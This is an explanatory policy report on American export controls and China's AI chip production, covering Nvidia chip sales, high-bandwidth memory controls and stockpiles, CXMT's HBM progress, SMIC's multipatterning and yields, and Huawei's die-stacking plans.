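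Beijing then held deliveries far below the American cap. McGuire had considered a Chinese refusal of the H20 and thought it was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. But China kept restricting imports after it got access to a better chip. A simpler explanation is that Beijing wants to keep a market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and accepts a shortage of computing power to do so.

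Chinese companies would buy far more if they could. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

China may legally get more computing power from slower chips than from faster ones. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. If these cards stay under the TPP limit of 4,800 for chips not sold for data centres, each has at most 0.3 times the processing performance of an H100. Three million of them would then equal up to 900,000 H100s, about as much as Huawei's entire output for 2026. They would be less useful in practice, because graphics cards of this kind use slower memory than HBM and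 lack the fast links of a data-centre chip. The orders may also go unfilled, since Beijing stopped purchases of a similar card in 2025 and could do so again.

### Should the limit follow what China can make?

A fixed limit becomes stricter every year as new chips get faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's fastest chip in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best it could export under the 2025 rules. Approving the H200 cut that to 3.54 times. Per dollar, the gap fell from about 5.2 times to 2.6. The January rule undid most of the tightening since 2022, and BIS has not said how it will decide when to loosen the limit again. In the agency's statement on the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said only that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

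One proposed principle is to tie the limit to what Chinese factories can produce in quantity. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, put forward a version in August 2025, which he called a rolling technical threshold. Washington would allow exports only slightly better than the chips China can mass-produce, and would also aim to hold China's total AI computing power to a tenth of America's. The attraction is that a chip no better than Huawei's gives a Chinese developer little that it could not buy at home, while Nvidia takes some of Huawei's customers. (Whether that second effect is worth having is part of the wider case for selling chips.)

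Under this principle, the H200 would have stayed off the list. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, half the H200's. McGuire expects no Huawei chip to beat the H200 until the Ascend 960, which will probably not be widely available before 2028.

Applying the principle would first require deciding what China can make in quantity. The Commerce Department expected China to produce 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's later figure for Huawei alone. Many of Huawei's chips that year were 910Cs built with foreign parts. The 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so counting it as a Chinese product would raise the limit by half. Huawei would also have some influence over the American limit through the specifications it announces.

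A second difficulty, already seen with the H20, is that a limit needs to cover every specification that matters, because a chip can trail Huawei's on one and match it on another. The H20 has less than a third of the Ascend 950's TPP but the same memory bandwidth as the 950DT, the better version of the 950.

McGuire's analysis suggests a more basic objection, that China's chips fall short in number as much as in quality. When domestic factories cannot meet demand, an imported chip adds to the total even if it is no better than a Chinese one. A million H20s would have about a sixth of the computing power of all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 but, going by Huawei's published specifications and Epoch AI's production estimates, slightly more memory bandwidth. A rolling threshold would let them in without a licence unless it also limited volume.

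The volume cap in the January rule does not fill that gap, because it depends on how many chips Americans buy, not on China's shortage. Chipmakers have the opposite complaint about a rolling threshold. If the limit allows only what Huawei can already supply, Chinese customers have little reason to buy American chips, and Beijing can easily justify telling them not to. The H20's sales of $50 million in one quarter are some evidence for that.

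Moolenaar's limit on China's total computing power addresses quantity more directly, but it would be very strict. By Epoch AI's figures, China already has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, so Washington could not approve any sales until that ratio fell. Officials would also need to know China's total, which ChinaTalk estimated by two independent methods but is confident of only to within a factor of ten.

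## Why is memory the tightest limit on Chinese AI chips, and how is it controlled?

Limits on finished chips don't stop China from making its own, but the scarcest part of Chinese AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had memory for every logic die, but only about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. Huawei is expected to make 1.5 million chips, more than Chinese memory alone would allow, because half of them will have no HBM and most of the others will use foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 will have HBM made in China.

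Chinese behaviour also suggests that memory is the main shortage. SemiAnalysis notes that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington for looser controls on HBM, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose.

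### Making an HBM stack

A memory maker starts with wafers of DRAM dies. It etches thousands of holes into the silicon, each at least ten times as deep as it is wide, and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry signals up and down the finished stack. The maker then glues the wafer to a stiff carrier and thins the wafer to about 50 micrometres, roughly the width of a fine hair, by grinding its back. Another etch removes a little more silicon to expose the buried ends of the copper. Finally, the maker cuts the wafer into dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die that manages the traffic to the processor. Tiny solder bumps join the layers.

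Small problems at each layer add up. If every layer has the same chance p of working, and one bad layer ruins the stack, then the share of good stacks with n layers is

Y = pⁿ

If a maker stacks eight layers of memory and gets each one right 96 percent of the time, 72 percent of its stacks will work. At 84 percent per layer, only 25 percent of eight-layer stacks will work, and 12 percent of twelve-layer stacks. This is a rough guide, because factories test dies before stacking them, but it shows why a maker can be good at ordinary DRAM and still struggle with HBM.

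### Why AI chips need such fast memory

William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" in 1994 for the mismatch between fast processors and slower memory, according to AI Frontiers.

Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 show how much memory speed matters for different kinds of work. Both have the same logic dies, but the 950DT has much faster memory. Suppose each runs the 70-billion-parameter model used to compare the H20 and the H100.

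Both the 950DT and the 950PR could process about 7,000 tokens a second during prefill, when arithmetic is the limit. During decode, the stage that produces the answer, memory bandwidth is the limit for a single user. The 950DT could produce 57 tokens a second and the 950PR only 23.

Huawei's 950PR chip uses memory that China can already make. Epoch AI thinks this memory is something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of DRAM. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the logic dies to be HBM. At the start of 2026, CXMT was producing plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes (GB) of memory, the same as the older 910C, but half the bandwidth.

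SemiAnalysis dismissed this option in 2025, arguing that slower memory was unsuitable for serving leading models at scale. Dividing the work between the two versions makes it more practical. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has similar speed and bandwidth to the 950PR, so the design is not just a stopgap. But Huawei still needs enough chips with HBM for decode, and its published plans to 2029 include no more Ascend chips with slower memory.

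### From HBM2E to HBM4

A stack's bandwidth is its number of data connections, or pins, multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 pins, and Notebookcheck gives a typical speed of 9.6 billion bits a second per pin, or about 1.2 trillion bytes a second for the stack. HBM4 doubles the number of pins. The Investor, a Korean business site, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix had begun supplying samples of a faster version, HBM4E, by mid-2026.

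| Generation | First mass production in South Korea | Pins | Billion bits per second, per pin | Approximate bandwidth per stack (GB per second) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 2020 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 460 | Ascend 910C |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 820 | Nvidia H100 |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,230 | Nvidia B300 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 or more | 2,050 or more | Nvidia Rubin |
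| HBM4E | samples only | 2,048 | up to 16 | up to 4,100 | |

Stacks have also grown in capacity, from 16 GB for a typical HBM2E stack with eight layers to 36 GB for HBM3E with twelve.

Huawei cannot simply put older HBM2E memory in its new 950DT chip. The 950DT has room for four stacks and needs about 1,000 GB a second from each, more than twice what HBM2E provides. The 910C can use HBM2E because it has eight stacks.

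### The December 2024 rule

BIS announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave exporters until 31 December to comply. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the controls cover HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" of more than 2 GB per second per square millimetre. This density is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area.

A stack covers about 110 square millimetres, so its limit is around 220 GB a second. HBM2E reaches roughly twice that, HBM3 nearly four times and HBM3E more than five times. Even HBM2E is therefore well over the limit, although SemiAnalysis describes the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

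SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control it. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that adding HBM to the same list entry as AI chips also brought it under the advanced computing version of that rule.

A supplier now needs a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other country in Group D:5, or to a company headquartered in one of them, wherever the delivery takes place. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews most applications with a presumption of denial. It presumes approval for companies that operate in China but have their headquarters and parent company elsewhere.

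Companies that use packaging plants in China can also qualify for a licence exception. *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limits it to stacks with a density below 3.3, which in practice means the generation before HBM2E. The supplier must have its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country, sell directly to the chip's designer and ship straight to the packaging plant. A Chinese-owned plant has to send the finished chips back to the supplier, which counts the stacks in them. If more than 1 percent are unaccounted for, the supplier must resolve the difference before shipping anything more, or report it to BIS within 60 days. The finished chips must also fall below the thresholds for AI chips.

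The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not apply the HBM limit to memory already built into another product, reasoning that the controls on the finished chip are enough. But since January 2026 it has reviewed applications to export the H200, which carries six stacks of HBM3E, to China case by case. BIS will therefore consider allowing HBM3E into China as part of an Nvidia chip, though it would normally refuse to license the export of the same six stacks to Huawei.

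The exemption makes some sense, because memory permanently packaged with one chip is little use for making another. The exemption therefore fits the goal of limiting Huawei's production better than the goal of limiting China's total supply of fast memory.

### The stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect. According to SemiAnalysis, 11.4 million came directly from Samsung, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance date. AI Frontiers gives the same total but says all of it came from Samsung, and values the last 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion.

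Epoch AI used the total to estimate how much memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, that each held 16 GB, and that one package in five failed during assembly:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| 13 million stacks × 16 GB | 208 million GB |
| Huawei's 80 percent share | 166.4 million GB |
| Memory in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, at 64 GB each | 19.2 million GB |
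| Memory in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, at 128 GB each | 78.1 million GB |
| Memory used, including failed packages: 97.3 million ÷ 0.8 | 121.6 million GB |
| Remaining memory: 166.4 million − 121.6 million | 44.8 million GB |
| Further 910Cs: 44.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 | 280,000 |

The answer depends heavily on Huawei's share of the purchases. The remaining memory would be enough for 150,000 chips if Huawei bought 70 percent, and for 410,000 if it bought 90 percent. SemiAnalysis estimates that the whole stockpile of 13 million stacks could equip 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each. That estimate assumes no packages fail, and with Epoch's allowance for failures it would be 1.3 million.

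Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. A one-month delay in enforcing the rule therefore gave Huawei much of the memory for two years of production.

The memory already inside Nvidia's chips could matter as much. An H200 has 141 GB, so the 600,000 reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would contain about 85 million GB, nearly twice what Epoch AI thinks Huawei had left. The H200's memory is also much faster than HBM2E.

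### Smuggled memory

AI Frontiers describes reports that, in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies exploited the exemption for built-in memory by loosely attaching Samsung HBM to very simple processors. The packages appeared to comply with the rule, but customers in China could easily remove the memory. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis, which publicised the scheme, believed it had stopped, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal. SemiAnalysis did not rule out other smuggling routes.

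Epoch AI assumes that smuggling continued on a smaller scale. It converts the two distributors' unusual revenue into an amount of memory by assuming a price of $15 per GB, and assumes that 80 percent of this memory went to Huawei. By this estimate, memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of its stockpile for 150,000 extra 910Cs in 2026. Memory smuggled in 2026 would equip another 80,000 chips, all 950DTs.

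The price used in the calculation is uncertain. Reuters reported in October 2026 that HBM could cost several times more through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged $30 per GB, the same revenue would mean they sold half as much memory. On the other hand, company accounts would not show memory smuggled through other distributors. Reuters' sources also said that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly turning to unofficial suppliers, so the trade probably did not end in 2025.

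AI Frontiers recommends that BIS warn chipmakers and packaging companies to watch for orders in which the memory would be easy to remove. This would leave the exemption in place for ordinary chips.

### Tools for making HBM

The December 2024 rule also restricted some of the machines that turn DRAM into HBM, including equipment for etching TSVs and for the later etch that exposes them. The controls apply to machines suited to mass production. For example, the TSV control covers tools that etch more than 7 micrometres a minute with less than 2 percent variation.

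Whether a machine is controlled depends partly on who makes it. Epoch AI lists Lam Research's TSV etching machines as controlled but Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled, and SemiAnalysis found that CXMT could still buy leading TSV equipment from Japan. Restrictions on machines that grind wafers thin are limited, and machines that cut wafers into dies are unrestricted. Most equipment for hybrid bonding, which future generations of HBM may need, is also uncontrolled.

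Some controlled machines have adequate substitutes. The rule restricts the newest HBM3 bonding machines made by Hanmi, a South Korean company, but SemiAnalysis says older ones are slower but can do the same job without adding much to the cost.

CXMT also stockpiled several years' worth of tools because it expected BIS to put it on the Entity List in December 2024. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT probably had enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. New controls would therefore limit its later expansion more than its current production.

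### Why is CXMT not on the Entity List?

BIS left CXMT out of its 140 additions to the Entity List in December 2024, reportedly after Japanese lobbying. In May 2025 there were reports that BIS was considering adding CXMT, but in AI Frontiers' view, Washington shelved the idea for diplomatic reasons. As of December 2026, CXMT is still not listed. The most recent additions, on 23 November, were seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026).

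CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's register of companies it believes have ties to the Chinese military. Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026. CXMT is suing to be removed. The list restricts the Pentagon's dealings with listed companies but does not stop anyone from selling them machines.

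Senator Tom Cotton wants to ban CXMT from the American market (Seyfferth, 2026, *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*). That could reduce CXMT's income, but it would not stop sales of American tools and parts to the company either. An Entity List entry would require licences for those sales.

An entry might still leave Japanese suppliers exempt, and other companies could take over part of the work. The Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are developing the ability to add TSVs and stack DRAM dies from CXMT. SemiAnalysis therefore recommends controls on all of China as well as on CXMT.

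### CXMT's progress with HBM

CXMT had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier, according to a Counterpoint Research estimate cited by Reuters. But it has difficulty with HBM.

Han and Li's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported in late 2025 that CXMT had given Huawei samples of HBM3. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that CXMT's HBM3 had been delayed to the second half of 2026. In August, Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports* relayed The Information's report that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. According to that report, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing it, and CXMT planned to expand production in 2027.

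The August news referred to trial production. Two months later, Reuters' sources expected limited commercial production to begin by the end of the year, although only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable. They put SK Hynix's yield at about 70 percent. In the simple model of an eight-layer stack, those yields would mean that CXMT gets each layer right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for SK Hynix.

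One source said that CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. Four standard HBM3 stacks would provide about 3,300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with the 4,000 GB/s Huawei advertises for the 950DT. CXMT has sent customers a second version of its HBM3E, with changes meant to improve the yield. Both versions are likely to cost more than foreign equivalents.

CXMT nevertheless plans to expand quickly. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimates of the number of wafers it will start each month for HBM:

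| End of year | HBM wafers per month | Share of CXMT's DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 8.6% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 13.1% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 20% |

The last row implies that CXMT will be able to process about 500,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2028. SemiAnalysis' 2025 report forecast that CXMT would not reach 490,000 until 2030, so expectations for its capacity have risen considerably.

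Epoch AI assumes that XMC, China's other HBM producer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and supplies only Huawei. It also expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

### How much HBM will China make in 2026?

Three estimates of how many AI chips Chinese memory could support in 2026 look fairly close, but they are based on very different amounts of memory.

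| | SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | AI Frontiers, February 2026 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM stacks made in China | about 2 million | about 7 million | roughly 1.5 million (implied) |
| Stacks per chip | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| AI chips supported | 250,000–300,000 | 600,000 | 240,000, for Huawei alone |

AI Frontiers' calculation works only if its 7 million "dies" are stacks. With eight stacks per chip and 70 percent of finished packages working, 7 million stacks are enough for about 610,000 chips. If they were individual DRAM dies, with eight in each stack, they would be enough for fewer than 80,000.

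The figure of 1.5 million stacks for Epoch AI is worked backwards from its figure of 240,000 chips. Those chips contain 960,000 stacks, and making them takes 1.2 million if a fifth of the packages fail. Other Chinese designers get a quarter of CXMT's output, which brings the total to around 1.5 million. Epoch AI assumes less memory than SemiAnalysis but reaches a similar number of chips because the 950DT needs half as many stacks as the 910C.

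Timing explains much of the remaining difference. Epoch AI assumes CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, rather than averaging that rate over the year. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an AI chip. Without these two adjustments, its estimate would be four times as high, at about 6 million stacks, which is close to AI Frontiers' figure.

The reports from CXMT support the lower estimates, and even 240,000 chips may be too high. With a five-month lag, Huawei can complete a chip in 2026 only if CXMT started its memory by July, but HBM3 production reportedly slipped to the second half of the year. If Huawei completed none of those 950DTs in 2026, its computing output for the year would be about 14 percent lower.

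### What happens when memory is less scarce?

Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a hypothetical Huawei that relies only on Chinese HBM. This leaves out the stockpile, smuggled stacks and the 950PR, so the gap is much larger than the roughly 26-fold difference in the companies' actual output for 2026.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
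| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. In 2026 almost all of the gap comes from memory, because Nvidia gets far more HBM wafers and its suppliers turn more of them into working stacks. By 2028 the difference in memory should be less than a sixth as large, but the gap in total computing power only halves because Nvidia gets much more computing power out of each gigabyte.

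This change comes mainly from Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which Epoch AI expects to make up most of the company's production in 2028. Epoch assumes the chip will perform 38 quadrillion FP4 operations a second with 256 GB of HBM, compared with 13.5 quadrillion and 288 GB for the B300. Nvidia would therefore get about three times as much computing power per gigabyte of HBM.

The forecast is sensitive to the assumed amount of memory per chip. Early reports gave Rubin Ultra about 1,000 GB, but later ones said Nvidia was considering as little as 192 GB because of the worldwide memory shortage. A chip with 1,000 GB would have a quarter as much computing power per gigabyte as Epoch AI assumes. Nvidia could also make far fewer of these chips from the same total supply of HBM.

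Smuggling alone would not make up the difference. Epoch AI considers an extreme case, which it calls implausible, where Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million, about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei could follow Nvidia by using less memory for each unit of computing power. It would then need more or larger logic dies for the same amount of HBM. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC's, so matching an Nvidia chip's computing power takes much more silicon. As memory becomes easier to get, the main limit is therefore likely to become the performance of Huawei's logic dies and the number SMIC can make. Epoch's model assumes SMIC can keep up until 2028. If it cannot, or if packaging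 plants become the limit, Huawei's output will be lower than the model predicts.

Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. If it also devotes over 30 percent of that capacity to HBM, it could process ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's more generous scenario assumes that China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, with 30 percent going to HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

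This is the optimistic assumption behind the estimate that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most about four-fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output, and 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The calculation assumes that all of Huawei's chips are Ascend 980s, each with 384 GB of HBM and eight times the speed of the 950. Huawei has not published specifications for the 980, so both figures are guesses based on its earlier plans. At that speed, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips. If Huawei halved the memory in each chip, the same amount of HBM would supply twice as many chips, but SMIC would have to make twice as many logic dies.

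## What can Chinese factories make without the best tools?

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's logic dies, has no EUV machines and relies on older DUV ones. Chinese factories can still buy some DUV machines and have engineers service them. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would restrict both sales and servicing.

### Which tools are off limits?

China has never had an EUV machine. In 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of one to China at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+.

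The rules BIS issued in October 2022 depended on what a factory made. Exporters needed a licence to send American tools or parts to a Chinese factory that produced any of these:

- logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM at 18 nanometres or below;
- flash memory (the kind that stores files) with 128 layers or more.

The same rules also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping such a factory, even if they worked for a foreign company and handled no American goods. Toolmakers quickly withdrew their American staff from the affected Chinese factories.

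Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered ASML's better immersion machines. Immersion machines are the most capable kind of DUV machine, and they print finer features by keeping a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, needed no Dutch licence at first. The United States restricted their sale to advanced Chinese factories in October 2023, and the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024.

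In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of tool and three types of software to its controls. It also extended the controls to many foreign machines that contain a chip made with American technology.

### Printing fine lines with older machines

The finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one pass depends on its light and its lens. The smallest possible half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is

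half-pitch = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot fall below 0.25. For immersion DUV, λ is 193 nanometres and NA is 1.35. The half-pitch is then at least 36 nanometres, so the lines are at least 72 nanometres apart. For ASML's standard EUV machines, with λ at 13.5 and NA at 0.33, the minimum distance is about 20 nanometres. Factories stay somewhat above both limits.

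A 7-nanometre-class chip has lines about 40 nanometres apart in its densest layers, so a factory with only DUV machines has to make those layers in several passes. One method splits the pattern between two masks. The factory prints and etches half of the lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the other half in the gaps. If the second pass is even a few nanometres out of place, some lines end up too close together.

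Another method avoids most of that risk. The factory prints a set of temporary lines and covers them with a thin film. It etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the pattern has twice as many lines at half the spacing. Repeating the process doubles the number again. Further passes through the lithography machine cut the lines to the right lengths.

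Both methods are slow and expensive. A layer that needs three exposures takes three times as long on the lithography machine, and every extra step can ruin more dies. If a process has 30 extra steps and each ruins 1 percent of the dies, about a quarter of them are lost. The second method also relies heavily on deposition and etching tools, which is one reason controls on those tools matter even to a factory that already has plenty of lithography machines.

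SMIC has nevertheless used multipatterning to pack 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its N+3 process, compared with 224 million for TSMC's N3P. At those densities, the two 400-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 950 have room for about 90 billion transistors. Nvidia's Rubin has two dies close to the maximum size of 850 square millimetres, with room for about 380 billion. Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950, so the fourfold difference in transistors explains only part of the gap. The rest comes from differences in arithmetic unit design, clock speed and power use.

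Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the 5-nanometre level or above until at least the end of the decade, and TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense throughout. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20 percent denser than N+3. Huawei will probably use it for the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028 and is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. If Huawei's designs did not improve, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950, or about 2,700 square millimetres, which is more than three dies of the maximum size. Huawei's plans for the next two years therefore depend mostly on larger dies and on packaging more of them together.

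### How much can SMIC make?

SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Customers in China provided 90.8 percent of it, according to Ma's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company's factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, up from 93.7 percent the previous quarter. Their monthly capacity is equivalent to 1.117 million 8-inch wafers, or about 500,000 of the 12-inch wafers that advanced factories use.

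Most of that capacity makes older kinds of chips. SMIC does not publish separate figures for its advanced processes, but it earns an average of only about $1,008 per 8-inch wafer, equivalent to $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. Foundries usually charge several times as much for a 7-nanometre wafer. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the strong quarter partly to demand for AI-related power, memory and controller chips, which are supporting parts for AI systems rather than AI processors.

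Reliable figures on yield are also scarce. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. That report is old and covers chips from before N+3.

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70 percent of the dies work. In the simple model with defects scattered at random, a larger die made on the same process has a yield of

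Y₂ = Y₁^(A₂/A₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the areas of the two dies. For an AI die of 800 square millimetres, this gives 0.7^(800/137), or about 12 percent. The example may be too pessimistic. If 40 percent of the Ascend 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies worked, the same formula would give 33 percent for a die of 800.

Even at the lower yield, Huawei's 2026 chips would not need many wafers. A 12-inch wafer fits around 143 of the Ascend 950's smaller dies. About 35 percent of them, or 50 dies, would work, enough for 25 chips. At that rate, the 1.07 million 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 3,500 wafers a month. If SMIC also made every die for the older 910Cs, it would need another 5,000 a month. The total is under 2 percent of SMIC's capacity, though only some of its factories can make such dies, and those production lines are also needed for phone processors. The small number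 of wafers needed fits the evidence that memory has limited chip production more than die supply has.

### Stacking one logic die on another

Huawei's long-term plan for compensating for SMIC's low transistor density is to stack dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. A designer divides a circuit between two dies, and a factory bonds one on top of the other so that they work as a single chip. This fits about twice as many transistors on each square millimetre of the package without making them smaller.

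Folding can also make a chip faster, because signals that would have crossed the whole die can take a short vertical path to the other layer instead. The slowest path limits the chip's speed, so shortening it lets the chip run faster. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the small circuits that boost a signal, so they save space and power.

Huawei hopes to stack memory on logic too. In today's packages, data enters and leaves a logic die at its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples its area, and roughly quadruples its computing power, but only doubles its perimeter. Memory bonded to the face of the die could have connections across the whole surface.

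The connections between the two dies have to be much denser than the solder bumps in HBM, so Huawei needs hybrid bonding, which joins the dies' copper pads directly. Huawei began with a phone processor in 2026. It reports that folding raised the chip's density by 54 percent, from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, while cutting power use by 41 percent and raising peak speed by 13 percent. A phone chip is easy to start with because it is small and draws only about 10 watts. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, and the heat from one layer has to escape through the other.

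The other difficulty is yield. If a factory bonds two dies without testing them first, both have to work, so the stack's yield is the square of the yield for one die. The table uses Epoch AI's assumed defect rate and excludes bonding failures.

| | Phone die (137 mm²) | Ascend 950 die (400 mm²) | Large AI die (800 mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield of one die | 70% | 35% | 12% |
| Yield of an untested stack of two | 49% | 12% | 1.6% |
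| Dies per 12-inch wafer | about 460 | about 143 | about 65 |
| Working stacks from two wafers, untested | 225 | 18 | 1 |
| Working stacks from two wafers, tested first | 320 | 50 | 8 |

The figures for untested dies apply when a factory bonds two whole wafers face to face, as EV Group's machines do. A factory can avoid much of the loss by testing the dies first, cutting up one wafer, and placing only its good dies on good positions on the other. Besi of the Netherlands is the leading maker of machines for this. Testing first would give eight large AI stacks from two wafers, which is eight times as many as without testing but still very few. Huawei would probably do better to fold smaller dies and place several stacks side by side.

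Folding also uses twice as much silicon for each chip. It helps with speed and space but does nothing for a shortage of wafers.

Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until the Ascend 990 in 2030. By 2031, it aims to reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre, matching the density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Two layers of its current technology could reach only about 310 million, so Huawei may need a third layer or a better process. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in its Feynman generation in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. Epoch AI estimates Feynman's density at over 500 million, nearly four times that of the unstacked Ascend 970 due the same year.

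### Which bonding tools can China buy?

Huawei's choice of technique makes sense because China can import most of the tools for it. Epoch AI lists the main steps:

| Step | Leading suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes through the silicon | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools only |
| Filling the holes with metal | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
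| Attaching wafers to temporary carriers and aligning them | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding whole wafers | EV Group | No |
| Bonding tested dies to a wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and finding defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Most machines that polish the copper surfaces before bonding are also free of export controls. The controlled tools matter more for adding a third layer, because its signals have to pass through the silicon of the middle die.

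Chinese companies appear to be buying more from Besi. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, when the company's total orders reached a record €250 million. Besi does not say how many of its Chinese customers work with Huawei. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) already uses hybrid bonding in its flash memory, which gives China experience to build on, though flash memory runs cooler than a processor and tolerates more defects.

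### Can China build its own machines?

Lithography machines are the hardest tools for China to replace. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

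Glass absorbs extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine also has to guide the light with extremely smooth mirrors in a vacuum. It must then line up each layer to within a few nanometres. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but factories did not use its machines for mass production until about 2019. China may be quicker because its engineers know that the design works and can study parts from older machines. Epoch AI still thinks Chinese lithography is unlikely to remove SMIC's limits before 2030.

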